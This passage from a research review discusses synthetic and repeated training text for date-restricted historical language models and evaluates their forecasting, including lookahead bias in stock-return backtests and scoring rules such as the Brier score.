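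That last figure is for a model nearly 12 times larger than any they trained, and it conflicts with DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter results. Differences in method can partly explain the conflict. Most of BeyondWeb's source pages were probably not in the RedPajama sample, so its synthetic text also added new content, whereas Qin and colleagues paraphrased only documents already in the corpus. They also measured loss on ordinary documents, but in their experiments loss predicted test scores equally well for paraphrased and repeated text, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

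Model size also affects how much synthetic text is useful for training. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* reports that the gains from synthetic maths text, made by recombining concepts from several documents, began to fade at around 300 billion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters reached its best performance after 1 trillion tokens, while a model with 3 billion parameters took 4 trillion tokens.

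Big developers use synthetic text heavily but seldom on its own. Hugging Face cites NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, a 6.3-trillion-token collection for which the company rephrased about 2 trillion tokens of web text. It also cites the Chinese company Z.ai, which generated 500 billion tokens of reasoning for a later training stage of its GLM-4.5 models. Arcee AI trained its AFM-4.5B model on 7 trillion tokens curated by DatologyAI, partly with BeyondWeb. None of these examples shows that a large model can be trained without human text.

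### What the scores hide

The number of tokens in a synthetic corpus doesn't include the data used to train the model that wrote it. Pleias states that Baguettotron used 10 to 50 times less data than models with similar or lower scores. That comparison excludes the trillions of tokens used to train the open models that helped write Baguettotron's training text. DatologyAI raises the same concern about one of its own experiments, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote continuations of existing web pages. The added text was as useful as new web pages, but Llama may have supplied facts from its own training data.

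Larger models mostly don't produce better training text when they rephrase existing text. Niklaus and colleagues got a score of 15.3 with maths problems from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and 14.8 with those from a 27-billion-parameter one. DatologyAI found little gain beyond 3 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote better text than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter one did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes worse. Larger models should do better if the main benefit is the knowledge they add, so these results are fairly good evidence that rephrasing helps mainly by changing the form of the text. This conclusion doesn't apply to textbook-style text, where the writing model has to supply the facts.

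*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) tests the point more directly, because the model that writes the synthetic text learns from the same limited corpus as the final model. The final model trained on 125 billion tokens of repeated human text and 75 billion tokens of synthetic text. It achieved 42% of the improvement that a corpus with 20 times as much human text would have brought.

Variety in synthetic training text can matter more than correctness. Niklaus and colleagues inspected 1,000 maths problems written by each of two models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. All of Qwen 3's had a complete solution, compared with 68% of SmolLM2's. The model trained on SmolLM2's text still scored higher, so a developer who checked only whether each document was well formed would have chosen the worse corpus. In a larger sample, about three-quarters of Qwen 3's outputs began with the word "Problem", while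 SmolLM2's had nearly 1,900 different openings.

Test scores can also rise because the training text resembles the test. In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues trained models on synthetic text that was close to a benchmark but contained none of its questions. They then compared scores on the benchmark with scores on other questions of similar difficulty. The synthetic text could inflate the benchmark score as much as training on the test questions. When the researchers rewrote GSM8K's problems with new settings but the same solution steps, these models' scores fell substantially. Many of the researchers had also worked on BeyondWeb and so have experience making synthetic training text.

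The usual check for contamination, which searches for runs of words copied from the tests, is too narrow to catch rephrased test questions. Niklaus and colleagues ran this check on their rephrased text and found slightly fewer matches than in the original web pages, but rephrasing changes the wording that the check relies on. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training corpus of Olmo 3, an open model, for passages with the same meaning as a test question. They found that such duplicates remain widespread and that word matching fails to detect them.

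An average over several tests can hide both gains and losses. Tables scored 18.7 points higher than DCLM on SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are in a given passage, which alone adds about 1.6 points to a simple average of twelve tests. On HellaSwag, the same format scored 7.7, against DCLM's 9.3. phi-1.5 gained nothing on HellaSwag either. A page about cooking or fishing contains many small details of how these activities usually go, and much of this detail is presumably lost when a model reduces the page to a table or a lesson. Niklaus and colleagues found that adding web text restores most of what synthetic text loses on such tests.

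Training on synthetic text also narrows a model's factual knowledge. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes models that Microsoft trained only on synthetic text, with up to twelve passes over it. Most of their scores kept improving and passed those of the earlier phi-3, but they did much worse on TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of miscellaneous facts. They also made up more false statements. Microsoft then reconsidered how much web text to include in phi-4's mixture. SYNTH has a similar limit by design, since it was generated mainly from 50,000 articles and can teach a model little about a minor politician or a bankrupt railway that none of them mentions.

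## Can synthetic text enlarge a historical corpus without bringing in the present?

Levine and colleagues trained talkie-1930 on 260 billion tokens of old text. If they wanted a trillion and could find no more old text, they would have to generate 740 billion tokens, about 2.8 for each real one, and 74% of the corpus would be synthetic. Luo and colleagues would need 17.5 synthetic tokens for each real one to bring TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens up to a trillion, which would make the corpus 95% synthetic.

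As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a date-restricted model trained mainly on synthetic text. Developers have used synthetic text to post-train date-restricted models, but the evidence about pretraining on it comes from experiments with modern text.

The talkie team estimates that it could collect a trillion tokens from real documents, so it may not need synthetic text to reach that size. Builders working in other languages have less choice about using synthetic text. The Polish corpus of *Wieszcz-XIX*, for example, has under 7 billion tokens and little room to grow.

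Experiments on modern text have tested synthetic shares close to 74%. Niklaus and colleagues got their best test scores with 60% to 80% synthetic text, while Kang and colleagues' models predicted ordinary documents best with about 30%. In both studies, however, an outside model wrote the synthetic text and may have added its own knowledge, which the builder of a date-restricted model has to keep out.

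### Rewording old documents with a modern model

Evans expects synthetic text to matter more for vintage models than for modern ones, because old text is scarcer. He suggests having another language model paraphrase, scramble or remix real documents. This method has the most evidence of a gain on modern text, but it also carries the greatest risk of leaking modern knowledge into the corpus.

A modern model can insert later facts while rewording, as modern transcription systems do. It can also pass on hindsight to the new model without stating any later fact. If a doctor in 1850 wrote that bad air causes cholera, a modern model might reword this as "bad air was thought to cause cholera", which implies that people later changed their minds. Or it might condense a newspaper from 1912 by keeping a paragraph about the Balkans and dropping one about Irish home rule. Every statement in the summary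 would date from 1912, but the selection may reflect what happened in 1914.

Even rare slips add up at this scale. If the reworded documents average 1,000 tokens, 740 billion tokens amount to 740 million documents. One slip in every 100,000 documents would contaminate 7,400 of them.

A builder could check the output against the source passage with a verifier like TypewriterLM's. The verifier would reject "was thought to" unless the passage contained a form of "think", but it would not detect the missing paragraph about Ireland. It would also limit variation in wording, which may provide much of the benefit of rewording.

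Rewording doesn't seem to need a large model. Niklaus and colleagues got good results with a 1-billion-parameter model, and several date-restricted models are larger than that, so one of them might be able to do the rewording.

### Letting one date-restricted model write for the next

In what Evans calls bootstrapping, a builder trains a weaker model on clean text from before 1900, uses it to generate more text, and trains a better 1900 model on the original and generated text together.

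Luo and colleagues did something similar on a small scale in post-training, using their own 1913 base model to write the questions for TypewriterLM's larger training set. This suggests that a weak model can be useful if it is trained for one narrow task instead of being relied on to follow instructions. General instructions would probably fail, since even talkie's conversational version struggles with complicated ones. The small models that reworded text so well for Niklaus and colleagues had learned from modern data how to follow instructions.

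Bootstrapping adds no later knowledge if the model that writes the text has none. That rules out talkie's conversational version, because its training used Claude models. A base model is safer, but it can still repeat leaks already in its corpus. If it has learned from a misdated volume that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, it may restate this in new documents, and nobody could trace those back to a catalogue error.

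The writing model also can't tell its successor anything about the world that the archive doesn't contain. In information theory, this is the data-processing inequality. Let W be the world of 1900, A the archive, and S the text generated by a model trained only on A. Then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; A)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. But a model doesn't learn everything in its corpus from one reading. Text that states a fact in other words, or beside a related fact from another book, may still help the successor to learn it.

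### Learning how documents relate to each other

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, by researchers at Apple and Stanford, describes the best-tested method of this kind. Ordinary pretraining treats each document as separate from the rest. It teaches a model how the words within a document depend on each other, but not how, say, a scientific paper relates to a newspaper article about the same discovery. The new method tries to learn these relations in three steps:

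1. A program represents every document in the corpus as a list of numbers and finds pairs (d₁, d₂) whose lists are similar.
2. The researchers take a model already pretrained on the corpus and train it further to write d₂ when given d₁. In other words, they raise the probability p(d₂ | d₁) over all the pairs.
3. They give this model documents drawn at random from the corpus, and it writes a new related document for each. The final model trains on the real and synthetic documents together.

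One document can be paired with several others, so the writing model learns that many different texts could follow from it. The researchers found that the model tended to take a document's central idea and write something new about it, often in another genre, rather than just paraphrase the document.

Tests of the method used a fixed number of training tokens. The baseline model went through the available real text 20 times. Another trained on the same real text plus synthetic documents, and an "oracle" model had access to much more real text. The table shows average accuracy on six question-answering tests, except in the last row, which shows perplexity (how uncertain a model is about the next token) on web pages kept out of training.

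| | 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text available (tokens) | 10 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| Baseline accuracy (%) | 47.7 | 55.4 | 58.3 |
| Gain with synthetic text (points) | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Gain with much more real text (points) | 5.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Share of the oracle's accuracy gain | 42% | 49% | 58% |
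| Share of the oracle's perplexity gain | 52% | about 17% | about 29% |

The synthetic text improved accuracy about half as much as the extra real text would have, and this share was slightly higher in the larger experiments. Its share of the perplexity improvement fell sharply in those experiments. Nearly half of the 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy gain also came from a single quiz-style test. A researcher who wants to measure how surprising real documents are to a date-restricted model, which is what perplexity measures, should therefore expect less from this method than the accuracy figures suggest.

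The oracle had 20 times as much real text, the figure given in the abstract, only in the smallest experiment. For the others, the researchers had 482 billion tokens of real text, a little under 10 times as much. The shortfall probably made little difference, because in a smaller check, training twice on 200 billion tokens worked almost as well as training once on 400 billion.

The method suits a closed archive because no outside model writes any of the text. The scale is also right, since TypewriterLM's corpus is about as large as the 50 billion tokens in the two bigger experiments. But the experiments used short web documents, whereas the average volume in the Harvard collection is about 246,000 tokens long. A builder would have to cut books into passages, which may not pair up as usefully as web pages do.

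The first step, pairing texts, could also bring in later knowledge. Before 1900, few readers would have connected Mendel's pea experiments with studies of chromosomes. A modern program might pair the two because later biologists did, and the writing model would then learn to connect them. To prevent this, a builder could find the pairs with a date-restricted encoder, such as one of Sarkar's StoriesLM models.

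Adding real text still seems to help when a model also trains on generated text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports results for SynPro, a method of generating extra training text from a small real corpus. The researchers trained each model until it stopped improving. When they increased the real text from 0.4 billion to 1.2 billion tokens, a 400-million-parameter model's average score rose from 47.8% to 51.8%.

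### Model collapse

When models train on text written by earlier models, rare content tends to disappear, and eventually most of the variety does too. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new training set, fine-tuned the next model on that set, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

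Chance alone can remove rare content. If a model imitates its corpus perfectly and generates a new one of the same size, a statement that occurs once in the original has about a 37% (e⁻¹) chance of being absent from the copy. If each later model is trained on the previous one's output, that chance rises to 63% by the third generation, and no later generation can recover a lost statement. A statement that occurs a hundred times in the original will almost certainly survive.

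Losing rare views could badly hurt a historical experiment. If one obscure pamphlet of 1910 gave good reasons to expect a long war, a researcher would want the model to learn from it. Synthetic text generated from other synthetic text would probably keep the common opinion but lose the pamphlet's argument.

In the chain above, each generation's text replaced the text before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept the real text in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, and added each generation's output to it. Their models did not collapse. They also proved a version of this for linear regression, a simple statistical method. If new data replace the old, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first model. If the data accumulate, it is only

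1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The essay *ai cannibalism* argues that the collapse results don't apply to real training, because developers never throw away all their real text. A builder of date-restricted models would have no reason to discard the archive either, and would probably need only one or two generations of synthetic text.

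Synthetic text can cause problems even when the real text is kept. Kang and colleagues examined a single generation of training on synthetic text. They saw no deterioration with rephrased documents at foreseeable scales, but mixtures with textbooks that a model had written from keywords showed patterns predicted by the theory of model collapse. This favours methods that start every synthetic document from a real one.

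Synthetic text also dilutes rare material. The trillion-token corpus would still contain the 1910 pamphlet, but if no synthetic document took up the pamphlet's argument, that argument's share of the training text would fall to about a quarter of what it was.

### Data with no historical content

Patterns that contain no language can't teach a model anything about later history. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained models on such patterns before training them on text. They hoped the models would learn general skills, such as working out a rule from examples, and then apply them to language.

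A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change according to one rule. Lee and colleagues used 12-by-12 grids in which each cell is in one of ten states. At every step, a small neural network determines a cell's next state from the three-by-three block around it. Each sequence uses a network with different random parameters, so a model can predict a sequence well only by inferring its rule from the earlier steps. To leave out trivial patterns, the researchers kept only sequences that a standard compression program could not shrink to half their size.

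In one experiment, researchers turned each two-by-two block of an automaton's cells into a token and trained models on 164 million of these tokens. They kept the models' parameters, except those tied to the vocabulary, and then trained the models on text in the usual way. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages, the early training on automata lowered final perplexity by about 6%. A model without the early training needed 1.6 times as many tokens to reach its final perplexity as the model with it needed to reach that same level. Early training on 164 million automaton tokens helped more than early training on 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

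The effect on reasoning tests was small. Given 32 attempts at each school maths problem in GSM8K, a 1.6-billion-parameter model solved 37.9% with the automata and 36.6% without them.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, cast doubt on most of this. They reproduced the setup and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. When they then changed the spread of the random initial values of the parameters for individual tokens, both models improved, but the one without automata improved more, and the difference between them disappeared. Some of the earlier gain therefore seems to have come from compensating for a poor starting point.

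They then compared the methods using the same total amount of computing. Models trained partly on automata, nested brackets or another artificial language never predicted real text better than models trained only on real text. The largest test used an 881-million-parameter model and 50 billion tokens, about the size of TypewriterLM's corpus. When the artificial data was added on top of the normal training, automata and brackets helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but not those with a billion.

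Lee and colleagues' largest model had more than three times as many parameters as any that Stern and colleagues trained, so an effect in larger models remains possible. But even the Polish corpus has far more than a billion tokens, so there is little reason to expect data from automata to make up for missing historical text. Stern and colleagues also found that models forgot what they had learned from the artificial data once they moved on to text. Mixing the data in throughout training prevented the forgetting but did not significantly improve predictions of real text.

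### Training on the same text again

A builder can also train on the real corpus several times, which doesn't require a model to generate text. In Stern and colleagues' experiments with 100 million real tokens, models trained on repeated real text predicted new text better than models trained with any of the synthetic data. Repetition adds nothing from outside the archive, although a model may memorise a leaked document better if it trains on it more often.

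Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 2.59 passes through their corpus. Stern and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that training on up to four passes is nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text. If none of talkie's 260 billion tokens were repeats, four passes would give 1.04 trillion tokens. By this rule, repetition alone would provide most of the benefit of the 740 billion synthetic tokens.

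Qin and colleagues are less optimistic about large models. They express the value of r extra passes as

R × (1 − e^(−r/R)), with R = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

The result is a multiple of the original corpus. R is the most that any number of extra passes could be worth. D is the number of real tokens and N is the number of parameters. K, ρ and σ are constants estimated from experiments. The exponents ρ and σ are both negative, so repetition helps less when a model is bigger or already has plenty of text.

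With their constants, R is about 1.1 for a model of talkie's size and corpus. Three extra passes would be worth about 270 billion new tokens, and the whole trillion-token run about 530 billion. The constants for paraphrases give a lower ceiling of about 1% of the corpus, so 740 billion paraphrased tokens would be worth only about 3 billion real ones. These are long extrapolations from much smaller models, and the figure for paraphrases is especially doubtful because it conflicts with DatologyAI's results. Still, repetition is cheaper and has no leakage risk of its own, so a builder should try it first.

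Wieszcz-XIX is the clearest test on real historical text. Kocur trained three models on the same Polish corpus for two passes, saving a copy of each after the first. The table shows the loss in nats per token on documents kept out of training.

| Parameters | Loss after one pass | Loss after two passes | Training time for both passes (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 million | 3.194 | 3.101 | 18.4 |
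| 107 million | 3.009 | 2.905 | 33.7 |
| 349 million | 2.792 | 2.673 | 92.6 |

The second pass lowered the loss by between 0.093 and 0.119. Moving to the next larger model lowered it about twice as much, by 0.196 for the first increase in size and 0.232 for the second. A larger model can also be a better use of the same computing time. The 107-million-parameter model did better after one pass, which took about 17 hours, than the 47-million-parameter model did after two.

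About half of the gain from the second pass came from its last stage, when Kocur gradually reduced the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers normally do this at the end of any run, even one with a single pass. The repetition itself therefore accounted for only about 0.05 to 0.06 nats, a quarter of the gain from using a larger model.

These results don't show that a builder of a large model should add parameters instead of repeating text. The two smaller Polish models had about 142 and 63 tokens of text per parameter, well above the usual 20, so they had room to benefit from more parameters, whereas Talkie is already at 20. Kocur also trained each model only once and never tried a third pass.

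A builder with much more computing power than text has better options than simply making more passes over the same text. Stern and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, kept improving results from a fixed corpus well after ordinary training would have begun to overfit, which means memorising the training text and getting worse at predicting new text. Kim's group used much stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising by constraining the model's parameters, and combined the predictions of several separately trained models.

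Running several models for every answer takes a lot of compute. Qin and colleagues note that Kim and colleagues also trained a single model to imitate one trained on many passes over the corpus, and that this gave most of the improvement of the combined models. For a historical corpus, this would be another form of bootstrapping. The first model would have learned only from the archive, so the second could imitate it without taking in anything modern.

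## What have date-restricted models shown about predicting the future?

Most of the evidence comes from share prices. Each company's share price moves every trading day, so researchers can test even a weak model on tens of thousands of forecasts. Date-restricted models can predict next-day returns from the news. There is much less published evidence on forecasts over decades, and it measures something other than forecasting.

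### From headline to return forecast

Yan and colleagues showed their DatedGPT models 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024, about 22 for each trading day. The model with a cutoff in one year read the next year's headlines and classified each as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. They turned these labels into numbers (+1, −1 and 0) and fitted the regression

r = α + δ + βs + ε

Here r is the company's return on the next trading day and s is the label. The terms α and δ remove each company's average return and each day's general market movement, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Multiplying β by the standard deviation of the labels gives the difference in return associated with a label one standard deviation higher. For the conversational version of DatedGPT, that difference was 28.3 basis points (0.283 percentage points).

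Yan and colleagues also simulated a portfolio that each day bought the shares with good headlines and sold short those with bad ones, betting that their prices would fall. They measured its performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return divided by the standard deviation of returns over a year. For the same average return, steadier profits give a higher ratio. For example, a portfolio that He and colleagues built with ChronoBERT returned an average of 61.0% a year with a standard deviation of 12.7%, so its Sharpe ratio was 4.80. The American stock market's ratio has long averaged well under 1.

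DatedGPT's simulated portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. A real investor would be unlikely to match that, because the portfolio trades every day and the figure apparently ignores trading costs. Still, the result shows that a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which does no better than chance on MMLU, can tell good company news from bad.

Predicting returns from news headlines is mostly a test of reading. Prices take time to reflect news, so a model that can interpret today's headline can predict part of tomorrow's price change with little knowledge of the world. He and colleagues got a Sharpe ratio of 3.42 on news from 2008 to 2023 even with a StoriesLM encoder whose training text ended in 1963. A regression fitted to earlier returns supplied the information about modern markets that the encoder lacked.

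### How large is the lookahead bias?

Yan and colleagues measured lookahead bias by having the model with a 2024 cutoff label the headlines from all eleven years. They repeated this with two other families of yearly models.

| Model | Sharpe ratio, cutoff before the headline | Sharpe ratio, 2024 cutoff | Lookahead premium (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, conversational | 3.20 | 3.65 | 26.4 |
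| DatedGPT, base | 0.78 | 1.27 | 7.7 |
| PIT-4B, conversational | 0.86 | 1.46 | 12.2 |
| PIT-4B, base | 3.37 | 3.52 | 40.1 |
| ChronoGPT, conversational | 0.59 | 1.22 | not significant |
| ChronoGPT, base | 0.18 | 0.18 | not significant |

The premium in the last column comes from a second regression:

r = α + δ + β₁s₁ + β₂(s₂ − s₁) + ε

The label s₁ comes from the model with the earlier cutoff and s₂ from the 2024 model. The premium is β₂ times the standard deviation of the difference between the labels.

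The 2024 model's labels alone had an effect of 33.0 basis points, only 4.7 more than the 28.3 that the models achieved without lookahead. Knowing the future therefore did not nearly double their predictive power, although DatedGPT's premium of 26.4 basis points could give that impression. The premium measures whether the 2024 label adds information when it differs from the label produced without lookahead.

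A second label can add information even if neither model knows the future. Two analysts who read the same headline make different mistakes, so both opinions together predict better than one. Suppose two models are equally good, each with an effect of m on its own, and their labels have a correlation of ρ. The regression would then report a premium of

m × √(2(1 − ρ)) / (1 + ρ)

Yan and colleagues' published coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.56. With m = 28.3, the formula gives about 17 basis points, so well over half of the reported premium could appear without lookahead bias. Comparing two models with the same cutoff, trained from different random starting values, would show how much of the premium arises without that bias.

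The rise in the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 is a better guide to how much lookahead inflates a backtest. Some of that rise may come from better training text in later years, but Yan and colleagues think this is unlikely because they trained every DatedGPT model from scratch on about the same number of tokens.

He and colleagues concluded that the bias is modest. They forecast returns from embeddings of company headlines, using a regression fitted only to earlier months. Each day their simulated portfolio bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest. From January 2008 to July 2023, the portfolio based on ChronoBERT had a Sharpe ratio of 4.80, statistically indistinguishable from the 4.90 achieved with Llama 3.1, a modern model more than 50 times ChronoBERT's size. ChronoBERT versions with later cutoffs, which had trained on text written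 after many of the headlines, did about as well as versions without that advantage.

The two teams' findings conflict less than their summaries suggest. Lookahead raised the Sharpe ratio by about 14% for conversational DatedGPT and 4% for PIT-4B's base model, and Llama's ratio was 2% higher than ChronoBERT's. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* also reports that portfolios built from PIT embeddings did nearly as well as those built from models without a date restriction. But PIT-4B has the largest premium in Yan and colleagues' regression, so much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of measure.

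How researchers use a model probably matters too. A model asked directly for a label can answer from memory of the outcome. A regression on the model's embeddings can use that memory only if it appears in the embeddings in the same way year after year. The regression can also compensate for a model's weaker grasp of language, as He and colleagues point out, which narrows the performance gap between good and bad models.

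When He and colleagues later asked ChronoGPT-Instruct for labels directly, its Sharpe ratio was 0.95, compared with 1.53 for a modern Qwen model and 1.76 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They concluded that at least 54% to 62% of the modern models' apparent predictive power remains without lookahead. They call this estimate conservative because the modern models are also better at language. A modern Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.38, so having read about the outcomes did not make up for its weaker ability.

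The choice of headlines could also change the result, because models have memorized some days much better than others. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured Llama-3.3-70B's confidence about which way a share had moved, without showing it the headline. Across 91,357 cases from 2012 to 2023, the median probability it gave to "up" or "down", as opposed to not knowing, was 0.23, but in a tenth of cases it was at least 0.999. A sample with many well-memorized days will therefore show more bias than a typical one.

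*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) reports that in the second of its two test periods, larger standard models earned less than smaller ones, while larger point-in-time models earned more. It attributes the difference to misleading information that the standard models had memorized. This explanation is plausible, but two periods are too few to rule out luck.

### Fifty quarters of economic growth

Economic growth provides far fewer outcomes to test forecasts against than share prices do. *Reading or Remembering?* tested whether language models that read Federal Reserve documents could improve forecasts of American growth between 2012 and 2024. Its 150 monthly forecasts covered only 50 quarters. Replacing a date-restricted model with a modern one changed the average error by a few percent, but whether it raised or lowered the error depended on whether the analysis left out 2020 or 2021. With so few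 quarters, the test could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 9% to 13%.

The same paper gave models only a date and asked whether growth in that quarter was above 2%. A model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so random guessing would score 0.5. ChronoGPT with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024.

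This could be mistaken for an ability to predict up to 13 years ahead. The paper attributes it to the model's general biases about dates and eras, which happened to match runs of good and bad years. The paper therefore compares modern models with models that could not know the answers, instead of with 0.5. Six of the seven modern models still did better than the date-restricted ChronoGPT models, which is evidence that they remembered which years had strong growth.

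### Talkie's surprise at later events

Levine and colleagues made what they call an early attempt to measure how talkie anticipates the future. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured how surprising each was to the model, in bits per byte. Surprise rose after 1930, most sharply in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues showed that events after a model's cutoff are also more surprising to TypewriterLM and other date-restricted models.

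A real forecaster's accuracy might fade in much the same way, but surprise is a poor measure of it. The probability of a description is roughly the probability of the event multiplied by the probability of those exact words, given that the event happened. In bits, the two parts add up:

−log₂ p(description) ≈ −log₂ p(event) − log₂ p(words | event)

The second part is usually far larger. If a model assigns an event a 1% chance instead of 50%, a 100-byte description of it becomes 5.6 bits more surprising, or 0.056 bits per byte. On Luo and colleagues' events, talkie's average surprise was 0.47 bits per byte higher after the cutoff than before it. For the first part alone to produce that difference in a 100-byte description, the probability of a typical event would have to fall by a factor of about 140 trillion.

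Most of the increase must therefore come from names, details and wording. A model might assign a high probability to someone launching a satellite and still give the word "Sputnik" a tiny probability. The descriptions are also in modern journalistic English, and Luo and colleagues showed with rewritten HellaSwag questions how much style alone can change a model's results.

Text leaked from after the cutoff lowers surprise instead. Talkie has learned something about Roosevelt's presidency and the Second World War, which probably makes the 1930s and 1940s less surprising than they should be. This may partly explain why the rise is most marked in the 1950s and 1960s rather than right after the cutoff.

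Asking talkie for predictions in words doesn't solve the problem. The technology news site The Decoder reports that talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. Without probabilities, we can't tell whether the first answer means that such a war is almost impossible or only somewhat unlikely.

Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* criticizes the talkie team for asserting the model's predictive abilities without giving researchers the evidence to reproduce the experiment. The request for evidence is reasonable, but the article overstates the team's claim. Levine and colleagues say they still need to develop tests that measure forecasting with more confidence.

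Surprise would be more informative if researchers compared it across two descriptions that differ only in the outcome, such as "Britain abandoned the gold standard in 1931" and "Britain kept the gold standard in 1931". Most of the effect of names and style would then cancel out.

### Calcifer Computing's temporal language model

The idea for talkie's surprise test came from the company Calcifer Computing, which builds models that treat the date of a text as something to learn. Duderstadt and Helm (2026) describe its first model, TLM-1, in *A Model of the Language Process*. They further trained a modern encoder on about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019. Each text began with a token for its year. During training, they hid 90% of these year tokens and some of the words, so the model learned to guess both. It guessed the right year 70% of the time.

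When they asked TLM-1 to complete "President ___ made a speech today", it answered "Obama" for every year, probably because of what the original encoder had learned or an imbalance in the newer text. Duderstadt and Helm corrected for this with Bayes' rule:

P(word | context, year) = P(word | context) × P(year | word, context) / P(year | context)

They replaced the first factor on the right, which reflects the model's general preference for Obama, with equal probabilities for the four most likely names. The answers then matched the presidents' actual terms. With the same method, the words filling the blank in "I am generally ___ about the future" shifted over the three decades from ones like "happy" and "comfortable" towards "concerned" and "cautious".

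All the year tokens started training with the same embedding. By the end, their embeddings lay along a curve in almost perfect chronological order (rank correlation 0.98). Duderstadt and Helm conjecture that extending the curve beyond 2019 would predict how people will write in later years.

They have not tested whether extending the curve predicts later language. A researcher could test this by training on text up to 2009, extending the curve to 2015 and scoring the predictions on texts from that year. TLM-1 could not provide a clean result because its original encoder had already learned from modern text, so the researcher would need to start from a date-restricted encoder. Success would show only that the method can predict language, which is easier to extrapolate than events.

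### What a proper long-horizon test needs

A proper test needs questions with several possible outcomes and a fixed date for the answer, worded so that a model of the period can understand them. People who write the questions today will tend to ask about things that happened. One remedy is to generate questions mechanically from statistics. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this with modern data, for example asking whether a share price will be above its current value on a later date. A historical version could use wheat prices or city populations.

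The model must then give a probability for each outcome. Small models often can't state probabilities reliably in words, but researchers can read them directly from the model's output probabilities. *Reading or Remembering?* compares the probabilities of two one-word answers under three wordings of each question. It subtracts the preference the model shows when "N/A" replaces the document, and discards the result if the three wordings favor different answers.

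A scoring rule measures how accurate the probabilities are. For a question with several possible outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of (p − y)² over all of them, where p is the probability given to an outcome and y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The score ranges from 0 to 2, and with two outcomes it is twice the yes-or-no version.

In an invented example, a model forecasts at the end of 1930 whether Britain and Germany will be at war, at peace without an alliance, or allied at the end of 1940. They were in fact at war. The table compares the model with two baselines, one based on how often each situation had occurred in the past (also with invented figures) and one that treats all three outcomes as equally likely. The log score is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better for both scores.

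| Forecast | At war (%) | At peace (%) | Allied (%) | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 15 | 75 | 10 | 1.295 | 1.90 |
| Past frequencies | 10 | 85 | 5 | 1.535 | 2.30 |
| Equal probabilities | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.667 | 1.10 |

The model's Brier score is (0.15 − 1)² + 0.75² + 0.10² = 1.295. This is 16% better than the score from past frequencies, so the model added information beyond those frequencies even though it gave peace a much higher probability than the actual outcome. Equal probabilities scored best here only because the outcome was unusual. They would score badly over many such questions, since most pairs of countries are at peace most of the time.

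Forecasters can't improve their expected score under either rule by misstating what they believe. For a yes-or-no question, suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. The expected Brier score, in the yes-or-no version, is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. The two rules differ mainly in how they treat extreme confidence. As *WorldReasoner* (2026) notes, the log score heavily penalises a forecaster who gave almost no probability to what happened. A model that called the war impossible would have an infinite log score.

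*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a model can score well on average and still be overconfident. Researchers should therefore also check calibration, meaning whether events the model gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

A forecasting score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tests models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and compares their scores with that of a forecast based only on how often such questions resolve to yes. If 90% of the questions in a set resolve to no, a forecaster who always gives yes a 10% chance gets a yes-or-no Brier score of 0.09 without reading any of them.

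As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published scores of this kind for a model with a cutoff before 1931. The tests that Levine and colleagues are planning should also measure how accuracy declines at longer horizons.

### How much a few decades can show

However good the questions are, history since 1930 contains only four complete, separate 20-year windows, and questions about the same window tend to succeed or fail together. If the results of n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

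n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

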